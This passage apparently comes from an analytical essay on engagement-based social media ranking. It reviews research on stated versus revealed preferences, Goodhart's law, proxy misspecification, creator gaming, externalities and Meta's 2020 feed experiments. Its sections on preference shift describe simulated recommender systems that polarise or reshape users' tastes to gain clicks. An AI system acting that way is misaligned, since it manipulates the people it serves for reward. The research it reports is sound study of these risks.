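The answers about what people wanted to see are the most direct test of the revealed-preference assumption. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the service with the ranked timeline. But participants rated the ranked tweets only slightly higher than the latest ones, and they rated the ranked political tweets lower. This modest result suggests that Twitter's ranking failed to give people the political tweets they wanted, but it doesn't suggest that they disliked the ranked feed as a whole.

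Some of the difference may come from the ranked timeline including tweets from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, rather than from how Twitter predicted engagement. A stranger's political tweet may be less welcome than a friend's. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged only the first ten tweets in each timeline at one moment.

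Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on what people said they wanted. Each participant had judged about twenty tweets, answering yes, no or indifferent, and the researchers picked the ten that participant rated highest. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this selection contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, and it left readers happier.

It also removed tweets by the other political side, which accounted for nearly all the drop in partisanship. Twitter's ranking had shown readers more from the other side than the chronological timeline did (16% of political tweets, against 11%). Participants did want less hostility, but mainly toward their own side. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before.

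A feed that follows people's considered preferences will also reflect the prejudices they hold on reflection. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook, which found that ranking by stated preference reduced how much people saw of their own racial or religious group. The findings may differ because people favour their own race without thinking but still favour their own party after thinking about it.

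Changing how ties are broken may be an easy way to reduce the side effect. With twenty tweets and only three possible answers, many tweets will tie. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, they removed much of the hostile content without showing people more of their own side. But they had only those twenty tweets to choose from, and about half had already been selected by Twitter's ranking. A platform with thousands of candidates could probably find more civil tweets from the other side.

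### The values that X amplifies

Milli and colleagues asked people about individual tweets. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people what they value in life and compared their answers with their feeds. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They measured values using a standard list of 19 basic values from psychology, which includes tradition, caring and hedonism.

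A browser extension collected each person's "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts they have chosen, and their "For You" feed, which X ranks. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers used these labels to work out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in "For You". They left out posts from accounts the person didn't follow, so those posts cannot explain the findings.

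Epstein and colleagues compared rankings of values using correlations, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one reverses the other. People's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts by the accounts they followed, with no difference between the parties, and a correlation of −0.15 with the values that X's ranking amplified. People had chosen accounts that shared their values to some extent, but X then tended to promote the posts that fitted those values less well.

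The researchers also recorded what some participants did in the following 24 hours.

| Correlation with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Values that X's ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, while their replies had almost no relation to their values. People often reply to object, yet X's formula weights a predicted reply far more heavily than a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop for Democrats in particular. When they reply to posts that conflict with their values, the model predicts more such replies, and X shows them more such posts.

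Michael Bernstein, the paper's senior author, explains that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, but platforms treat both as a sign that they want more (Stanford HAI, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). Young people interviewed for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* said they had interacted with posts out of curiosity, disagreement or a wish to support someone, and then received more posts of that kind.

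The loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Epstein and colleagues analysed only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. About 65 of these (6.8%) were replies, which is very few for a comparison between two parties. The paper also appears to compare everyone's values with one average pattern of amplification, instead of with the pattern in their own feed. If so, the difference between the parties could come from a single bias in X's ranking that happens to match Republicans' values better. The researchers say the loop still needs a causal test.

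A replication found a similar correlation for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). It is therefore safer to say that X's ranking ran against the values of Democrats than against those of its users as a whole. Stanford HAI also goes further than the paper by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The figures for likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement, suggest the opposite.

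Epstein and colleagues found that X amplified the group of values that includes tradition, security and obeying rules about four times as much as the group that includes novelty. This is also a little surprising, because *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* argues that engagement favours individual values such as enjoyment and novelty. Posts about caring for others or protecting nature were less likely to appear, and so were posts about personal success and status.

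### Young adults and the news

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied the same gap in a much smaller sample of 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources than to posts from low-quality ones, but engaged with both about equally in the timed feed.

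The study cannot show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues wanted to learn how people explain it and left out four people who did not have one. Reflection was also not the only difference between the two tasks. Participants could react to as many posts as they liked, but they had a limited number of coins to divide among the posts. A person might click on everything in the first task and still have clear priorities in the second.

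The follow-up interviews are more informative. Each participant designed a news feed for one of three invented people, such as an undecided 18-year-old, by choosing and ordering posts from a set of 15. The researchers then showed them the same posts ranked by total engagement. The participants' feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top, and they resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. One participant called the engagement ranking a "war zone", and most preferred their own version.

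These feeds contained about as broad a political mix as the engagement ranking did, unlike the timeline that Milli and colleagues built from people's answers. Several participants deliberately put opposing views side by side. But the participants were choosing for somebody else, and people may be more willing to recommend balanced news to a stranger than to choose it for themselves.

Four of the 20 produced something close to an engagement-ranked feed. Two did so on purpose, because they approached the job as a social media company would. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which sources were reliable, so they ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts. If people want accuracy but cannot recognise it, asking them what they want is not enough to produce an accurate feed.

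### How far to trust what people say

All this evidence rests on the assumption that people's statements are a better guide to what they want than their behavior is. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar assumption in their model, which counts only the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. But there are good reasons to distrust stated preferences too.

People may understate how much they want gossip and insults in order to look good to researchers. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by using invented readers and by not labelling any category as divisive. The Twitter results give a better reason to think that the bias is not the whole explanation. If participants had mainly wanted to seem fair-minded, they would have turned down attacks on their opponents as well as attacks on their own side, but they did not.

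Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Milli and colleagues asked whether people wanted to be shown tweets like the one in front of them. Someone might say no to a report of a massacre because it is upsetting, but yes if asked whether the report was important. Epstein and colleagues asked about values in general, which are even further from what a person wants to see on their phone at a given moment. Someone who ranks caring for others above everything else may open X to read about football, so a feed that doesn't match their values could still suit them quite well.

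Economists' main objection to asking people what they want is that anyone can ask for more documentaries without having to sit through them, whereas a choice uses up money or time. This argument is strong when people are buying a car but much weaker for a feed, where a click takes a second or two and most people make it without thinking.

Stated preferences partly predict behaviour. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 news readers had listed with the stories they clicked on. For 77% of readers, the list included the category they clicked on most. The figure was still 62% when the lists were shuffled among readers, because many people like the same popular categories. The lists overlapped with readers' main reading categories only slightly more than expected by chance. They captured readers' strongest interest but missed much of the variety in what they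 read.

In the experiments behind *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, people set weights on the values they wanted in their feed. They recognised the resulting feed more often than chance, 73% of the time when it used one value and 62% when it used several, so the weights made a noticeable but modest difference. The order of these feeds was almost unrelated to the order of the engagement-ranked ones, with an average correlation of 0.06. The researchers conclude that current ranking does not reflect users' desired values. The near-zero correlation is consistent with that, but it suggests that the ranking is largely unrelated to those values rather than opposed to them.

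### The defence that people know what they enjoy

A defender of engagement can accept all this and still argue that adults know what they enjoy. Someone who spends half an hour on silly videos after work has not necessarily made a mistake, even if they would rather tell a survey that they are interested in current affairs. The evidence partly supports this defence. Readers of Twitter's ranked timeline were slightly happier as well as angrier, and they liked its tweets slightly more overall. Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that not everything that appeals to impulse makes people worse off.

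The defence is weaker when it relies on people coming back. In the model, a user returns as long as a visit is better than nothing. With p at 0.8, the user in the first example comes back for a benefit of 1, even though a less compulsive feed would have given them 5. Returning shows that the service has some value to them, but it is weak evidence that the company has chosen a good objective.

Choosing to visit a platform reflects what people want only if they judge correctly whether the visit will be worth it. If they did, giving up social media should make them worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using it were no less happy, and some seemed happier. Habit, which their model leaves out, is one possible explanation. People are not very good at judging their feeds either. In a study of X, participants thought its ranking agreed slightly with their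 values, but on average it went against them.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* recommends that platforms keep using engagement data, which are plentiful, and use the scarcer survey answers to interpret them. Some kinds of behaviour are also better evidence of what people want than others. In the data from X, the posts people reposted fitted their values best, and the posts they replied to fitted them worst. Yet the ranking formula Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply 13.5 times the weight of a predicted repost.

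## What happens when an imperfect measure is optimised

Clicks, likes and replies are imperfect evidence of what people want. A researcher could still learn something about which of two feeds people prefer by counting likes. But a ranking system that uses the same count searches thousands of posts for the few that score highest, so it is especially likely to pick posts that score higher than they should.

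Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made it popular. People usually quote her version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

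A measure can be imperfect in several ways. It may be noisy, meaning that random errors push it above or below the true value, and optimising it then yields less than the scores indicate. It may also omit something that matters to people, in which case optimising it can leave them worse off than before.

### Noisy measures

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player.

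El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error unrelated to it. Suppose that the true value of posts and the errors both follow bell curves with the same spread, and that a feed shows the top 1% of posts by M. In standard deviations of true value, those posts will average about 3.8 above the mean on M but only 1.9 above the mean in true value, because error accounts for half of their lead on M. Selecting posts directly on true value would raise that 1.9 to 2.7.

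A noisier measure produces a bigger shortfall. Predicted survey answers, for example, have a typical correlation of 0.2. If the distributions are normal, the top 1% of posts chosen by such a prediction are only about half a standard deviation better than average. That is still better than choosing at random, so a noisy measure can be well worth using.

Engineers can also correct for noise by moving each score towards the average, and moving it further when less evidence supports it. A new post with three likes from four viewers would then no longer rank above an older one with 600 likes from 1,000.

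Errors that follow a bell curve are rarely huge, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the effect of optimising an imperfect measure depends heavily on how common huge errors are. They studied a goal whose true value ranges from 0 to 1, measured with different kinds of error. With exponentially distributed errors, stricter selection improves the true value up to a point and then makes no difference. With errors that follow a power law, under which huge errors are much more common, stricter selection first raises the true value and then lowers it until the chosen posts are no better than average. By then a post can reach the top only through a huge error, which a worthless post is about as likely to have as a good one.

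El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that if a measure's errors follow a power law and its correlation with the goal is 0.9, selecting much less than the top half of the candidates can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that shows 35 posts out of a few thousand is about that selective, and no measure of engagement comes close to that correlation. It is less clear whether the errors in engagement follow a power law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that feedback between an algorithm and its users could produce such errors, but they call this part of their discussion somewhat speculative.

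Even in the power-law case, the selected posts are no worse on average than a random sample. If errors are unrelated to value, a better post is at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given score. A feed can do worse than random selection only if something about bad posts raises their scores.

### Measures that leave something out

This can happen when a measure counts only some of what people value. Suppose each post's limited space and effort are split between excitement (*a*) and accuracy (*b*), so that a + b = 1. People value both, with diminishing returns, and a post's true value is √a + √b. The feed's proxy counts only *a*.

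| *a* (the proxy) | *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

If posts start at a = 0.2, optimising the proxy helps at first, because the posts were rather dull. True value peaks at a = 0.5. By a = 0.8, the proxy has quadrupled but true value has fallen back to its starting level. The last step, from 0.99 to 1, loses more true value than the feed gained in reaching the peak, and leaves it at the lowest true value that any mix of *a* and *b* can have. The proxy rises throughout, so it gives no sign that the peak has passed, just as session length gave none in the model of an impulsive and a reflective self.

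*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine a fixed proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the machine raises the proxy step by step as far as it will go.

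If this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could reduce a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

How much this matters depends on how low the minimum is. In the example above, *b* cannot fall below zero and the true value cannot fall below 1. The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives the conditions under which the true value has no such floor. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall very low. Optimising the proxy for long enough then takes the true value below any given level. Diminishing returns like those in the example, together with some technical assumptions,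 satisfy the first condition.

Their illustration is a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The best possible feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises a proxy made up of only revenue and engagement quality ends up with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1. The simulated feed starts in chronological or random order, with plenty of diversity and well-being. As the system optimises the proxy, the feed's true value rises, levels off and then falls below where it began, whichever two of the four attributes the designer puts in the proxy.

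The theorem does not prove that engagement ranking has harmed people. It describes where optimisation ends up but not how long that takes, so a real feed could be anywhere in the table. Real feeds also differ from the model in ways that help, because a ranking system can only choose among posts that exist, and companies change their weights and add quality scores. The theorem does undermine the argument that engagement must be a good objective because feeds improved while companies optimised it, since the first half of the table shows the same improvement.

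Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing their assumptions can remove the harm. For example, the machine could be allowed to raise the proxy only in ways that leave the missing attributes unchanged. Or the person could regularly revise the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources each one uses. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups their paper with others that propose limiting how hard a system optimises.

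Platforms already do something close to regular revision, but in the model it works only if the machine changes things slowly compared with how often the person steps in. The person must also be able to see the missing attributes. Companies often leave something like community well-being out of the formula because they have no good way to measure it, which also makes it hard for them to notice when it falls.

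### What the most engaging posts are like

Whether a feed is past the peak depends partly on how quality relates to engagement among the posts competing for the top places. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) provide the broadest evidence in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*. They collected nearly 11 million posts with links to news sites, mostly from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They rated each site using the combined judgements of fact-checkers, journalists and academics, and compared posts by the same user so that differences between popular and unpopular accounts could not affect the result.

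On all seven platforms, users got more likes and reshares when they linked to lower-quality sites. The gap between the worst and the best sites was about 7%. High-quality news still received far more engagement in total, because people posted much more of it.

The 7% figure is statistically solid, but the relationship is very weak. When a site's quality was one standard deviation higher, engagement was only about 0.01 standard deviations lower. Engagement is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a news source, but on these figures, selecting for it would favour bad sources only slightly. Mosleh and colleagues also found that the gap came more from weak engagement with well-known outlets, such as the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, than from unusually high engagement with the worst sites.

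The gap was particularly large on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so ranking algorithms cannot be the whole explanation. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that people may prefer content that is novel, negative or moralising. Ranking by engagement is still a problem, because it uses people's existing preferences to decide what others see. On X, the only platform with data on views, posts linking to worse sites also got more views, but the relationship was only a fifth as strong as it was for engagement. X may have been limiting the reach of such posts, or the people who reshared them may have had few followers.

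An average over millions of posts can hide problems among the most-viewed ones, where older evidence from Facebook looks worse. The company used to ask users whether posts were good or bad for the world. An internal analysis from 2020, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that the most widely seen posts, especially the top 1 to 2%, were more often "bad for the world" than average and less often "good for the world". Facebook also published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links during 2021 and 2022. Between 60% and 80% of them failed basic checks, for example because the account was anonymous or had copied the content. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

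These findings are harder to interpret than they look, because ranking had already selected the posts. Suppose there are 400 candidate posts. Half are engaging, half are good, and the two qualities are unrelated, so there are 100 posts of each combination. If the feed shows every post that is engaging, good or both, it shows all 200 engaging posts, half of which are good, and the 100 unengaging posts that are good. Anyone who looked only at these 300 posts would conclude that engaging posts tend to be worse, even though engagement and quality are unrelated among the candidates.

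Facebook's feed used both engagement predictions and quality scores, so a bad post needed unusually high predicted engagement to reach a large audience. The survey result may also have a simpler explanation. Most posts reach people who chose to follow the author, while a post with huge reach also reaches many people who don't follow the author and may judge it more harshly.

Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one doesn't solve the problem either. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a chronological feed in 2020, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But the normal feeds used quality scores as well as engagement, and the quality scores may explain the difference. The platform staff and researchers at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop knew about these difficulties, but many still reported a negative relationship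 between quality and engagement, and felt there was often enough evidence to infer one.

Mosleh and colleagues largely avoided this problem by collecting posts whether or not many people had seen them. But users also select what they post. Someone who normally shares reputable news may link to a dubious site only when the story is unusually striking, and the post would then get more engagement because the story is striking. A company could get a more reliable answer by having people rate a random sample of candidate posts before any ranking.

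### When ranking changes what people like

What people see affects what they want later, although we have so far treated their tastes as fixed. A system can therefore raise its score either by serving people's tastes better or by changing them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that such changes are not always bad. But a news service that became more accurate by making its readers more predictable would not be doing what its designers intended.

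A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggests how a company could miss this in testing. Their simulated users increasingly ask for whatever they have already seen, and the test used to select an algorithm underestimates this effect. Across the candidate algorithms, test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with users' actual satisfaction. Yet of 100,000 candidates, the one with the best test score produced a satisfaction of 986, while the best available produced 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang built the error into the test and don't present the result as strong evidence about practice. But it shows why a company shouldn't rely on a good average correlation when it plans to pick the algorithm with the highest score.

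Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news service in which seeing an article at the top of the page made users more interested in its topic, and users who were not interested in the top article came back less often. A small neural network learned to predict what each user would click. The researchers then trained 20 such networks in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this copying, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users also changed faster.

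Each network was trained only to predict the next click, so its training did not reward planning ahead. But networks were more likely to be copied if their earlier recommendations had made their users predictable. A company's launch tests resemble this copying step, since engineers keep the versions that score best. In principle, a company could unintentionally select versions that change people's tastes.

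The incentive is more direct with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, say that a recommender exploits "user tampering" when it would have learned to recommend something different if recommendations could not affect people's preferences.

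Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward for every click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more partisan, which raises their chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to a maximum of 75%. This rule is a simplified version of findings from research into polarisation.

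A recommender that showed this user only left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If showing ten right-wing articles first raised the chance of a click on each left-wing article to 75%, those ten would bring in one click on average and the 20 left-wing articles that followed would bring in 15, for a total of 16. The system learned a strategy of this sort. For both left-wing and right-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's side, the second quarter mostly showing the opposing side, and the second half showing the user's own side. It gave centrists what they liked. A much cruder strategy, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards, but the system kept learning to polarise people when the researchers retrained it.

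In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared a recommender trained for long-run engagement with a short-sighted one that considers only the next choice. Their simulated users behave less randomly when they have particular tastes, which makes them easier to satisfy. The table shows how well the recommended items matched users' tastes, depending on which tastes are the standard.

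| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but by users' original standards its recommendations were worthless. The long-run recommender had moved nearly everyone towards the same tastes. The short-sighted one pushed people in the same direction but less strongly, so making a system short-sighted reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

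The penalty largely prevented the shift but reduced engagement somewhat. Someone also has to decide which changes are acceptable, because people's tastes change without any manipulation, and a person who has come to love opera may be glad of it. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as a stand-in for how tastes would develop naturally, and acknowledge that their penalty will sometimes discourage harmless changes.

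None of these simulations shows that real feeds manipulate people. In each one, the researchers decided how recommendations would affect users, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive. They also say nobody had yet measured how much such unwanted influence occurs in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans say their simulation contributes less to understanding how tampering would appear in a real system.

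The conditions for the problem exist outside simulations, since Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta that used reinforcement learning for recommendations and improved performance considerably. X's published system is less worrying in this respect because it predicts immediate reactions and combines them with fixed weights. Companies that keep some users on a chronological feed for years could look for the effect directly by occasionally showing those users and everyone else the same random posts and checking whether the two groups' tastes diverge over time.

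### When creators write for the score

There is much better evidence that ranking changes what people post. European political parties say Facebook's 2018 ranking formula led them to change their posts, and web publishers have long adapted their pages to search engines. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook found in 2019 that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already attracted a lot of engagement.

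Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators competing for places in a feed. Each creator chooses how much to invest in quality and how much to use tricks such as clickbait. Both increase engagement, but tricks take less effort. Users benefit from quality and dislike tricks, and they ignore a post if reading it would leave them worse off.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the main effect. Suppose a user's benefit from a post is 1 + quality − tricks, and engagement is quality + tricks. Tricks are free, while each unit of quality costs the creator 1. Users turn away if their benefit falls below 0, so a creator who invests nothing in quality can add one unit of tricks, for an engagement of 1. A creator with a quality of 0.5 can add 1.5 units, for an engagement of 2. Under engagement ranking, every creator adds tricks up to the limit and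 users get a benefit of 0. If the platform recommended posts at random, creators would have no reason to add quality or tricks, and users would get a benefit of 1.

Users in this example are worse off with engagement ranking even though the posts are of higher quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this can also happen in their fuller model, in which users differ in how much trickery they will tolerate. They also show that once creators have adapted, engagement ranking can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. So even a platform that cared only about engagement might do better with another objective. It would first need a measure of quality that creators couldn't game as easily as engagement.

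The model also predicts that tricks and quality will tend to go together, because only good posts can contain many tricks without driving users away. Immorlica and colleagues found this pattern in Twitter data. Some well-made YouTube videos, for example, have absurd titles. A filter that removes every post with an exaggerated headline would therefore remove some of the best content.

Immorlica and colleagues' most surprising result is that quality can fall when tricks take more effort. In their example, being shown is worth 1 to a creator, so nobody will put more than 1 unit of effort into a post. When tricks take no effort, the best posts have a quality of 1. When a unit of tricks takes half as much effort as a unit of quality, creators also have to put effort into the tricks they need to compete, and the highest quality they can reach is one third. They suggest that platforms might therefore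 improve quality by being more open about what they reward, since this makes gaming easier. On that reasoning, X's publication of its weights could lead to better posts as well as more tricks.

This advice assumes that users know before they open a post whether it will be worth their time. That assumption is least realistic for clickbait, which works because users don't know, so tricks that are easier to produce could harm them more than the model predicts.

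### When users steer the score

Many users also respond to ranking, using a rough idea of how feeds work to get what they want. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, describe someone who likes and watches niche videos more often than they want to at that moment so that the feed will show more of them, which makes each like partly an instruction. Similarly, someone may avoid clicking on a story that interests them because they don't want ten more like it. A model that treats these records as plain evidence of enjoyment will be wrong in both cases.

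People also try to influence what others see. When Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to affect other people's feeds. The sample is small and came from an online survey panel, so the true share could be quite different. Some of this activity is organised. On TikTok, for example, readers have encouraged one another to engage with books by marginalised authors whom they believe the algorithm suppresses.

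Fedorova and colleagues studied when users' rating campaigns can improve recommendations for a minority. Their model covers recommenders that infer one person's tastes from those of similar people. If a system learns from limited data, it may learn the majority's tastes but miss a minority's, and people in the minority then get popular items they don't want. Members of the majority can help by rating a niche item higher than they think it deserves. The boost has to be large enough for the system to learn the minority's tastes, but small enough that the system doesn't treat the campaigners as members of the minority.

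They tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where people log and review books. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it on data in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books also added niche ones to their shelves. Recommendations for the readers of those niche books improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Real campaigns would rarely involve so many people. People could also use the same methods to promote spam or bury a rival's work.

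Such campaigns protest against the ranking, but they consist of extra likes, views and comments. In the model, a platform that values engagement therefore gains from them, and it could not tell from its engagement figures whether users were protesting or satisfied.

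## Effects on society that individual feedback does not record

Feeds that make every user happy could still be bad for society, because everything the company measures, from clicks to survey answers, concerns a post's effect on the person who saw it. This would be true even if the company had fixed every problem described so far, so that its model predicted exactly what each person would want to see after a week's thought and nobody gamed the score.

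Economists call a cost or benefit to a third party an externality. For example, a teenager's classmates may enjoy a video mocking her, and their likes train the ranking model. If she has no account, the company's data don't record how the video affected her.

Other effects are too small for any one person to notice. If a steady supply of crime stories makes a million people in a city slightly warier of strangers, none of them has much to complain about, but the city may still become a worse place to live, particularly for newcomers.

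Some goods also exist only if enough people support them. Imagine a town where each resident would rather read about celebrities than about the council. One reader's clicks won't decide whether the local newspaper survives. But if a feed gives all the residents what they prefer, the newspaper may close and leave nobody to report on the council, which most residents would have paid to prevent. Asking them whether each celebrity story was worth their time wouldn't reveal this loss, since they could all honestly answer yes.

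Examples like these are easy to invent, but the effects are hard to measure. One group of economists has estimated a monetary value for similar effects.

### What students would pay for everyone to leave

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied how more than 1,000 American college students value TikTok and Instagram. The researchers asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks. They told the students that they would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to those whose answers implied they would accept it. This gave students a reason to answer truthfully, because anyone who exaggerated could miss an offer they would have gladly taken.

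The researchers asked about three situations. The averages below are for current users and come from *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the researchers' summary for policymakers.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and everyone else stays | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student leaves and the researchers ask the other participants at the university to leave too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
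| All participants at the university leave, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

When everyone on a campus uses TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off than if nobody there did. A user who left alone would lose another $55, for a total loss of $79. It therefore makes sense for each student to stay, even though the average user would pay for everybody to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. When they asked users who wanted an app gone why they still used it, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, which 40% gave for TikTok and 76% for Instagram.

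Only the first row of the table resembles anything in a company's own data. Students open the app every day and would want a fair amount of money to stop, so revealed preference suggests that it serves them well. Asking them about individual videos wouldn't reveal the trap either, because they may enjoy the videos. A platform's engagement data also leave out non-users, who most wanted it gone. Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83% would have paid something for the shutdown, as would 56% of those who didn't use Instagram.

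The students might have disliked technology companies, or the wording of the questions might have pushed them towards negative answers. To check, the researchers repeated the study with navigation apps, which people don't generally use for fear of missing out. The value of those apps stayed clearly positive, and only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without them.

Another worry is that students doubted a mass shutdown would happen. According to the 2023 working paper by Bursztyn and colleagues, the shutdown would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, and participants put the chance of an Instagram shutdown at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform, which suggests that doubt made the trap look smaller than it is.

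The TikTok result is less certain than the $24 figure makes it seem. About 60% of TikTok users valued the four-week shutdown enough to pay for it, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Some people may like the idea of a month off with all their friends but hate to lose the app for good. The two measures are closer for Instagram, at 46% and 57%. College students probably also worry more than older people about being left out.

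### Turning ranking off before an election

These prices are for whole platforms, so we can't tell from them how much of the harm comes from ranking. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), a team from Meta and outside academia, tested ranking itself during the 2020 US election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). From late September to late December, the researchers gave a random group of them a chronological feed and left the others with the platform's usual one.

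People with the chronological feed spent about 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. But on Facebook they also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, and the amount of uncivil content they saw fell by almost half, as Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

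After three months, however, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization (dislike of the other political side), polarization on issues, or political knowledge.

Other experiments from the same project gave similar results. In one, Facebook users whose feeds contained no reshared posts saw less political news and seemed to know less about current events, but they were no less polarised. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes another, in which researchers cut by about a third the content that 23,377 people saw from politically like-minded sources. Participants saw less uncivil language, but there was no measurable change in any of eight attitudes and beliefs. In the most recently published experiment, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), researchers removed political adverts from some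 users' feeds for six weeks and detected no effect on political knowledge or polarisation.

Meta helped choose the questions and methods. Michael Wagner, the academic the project had asked to observe it, concluded that this made the researchers less independent, though he also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

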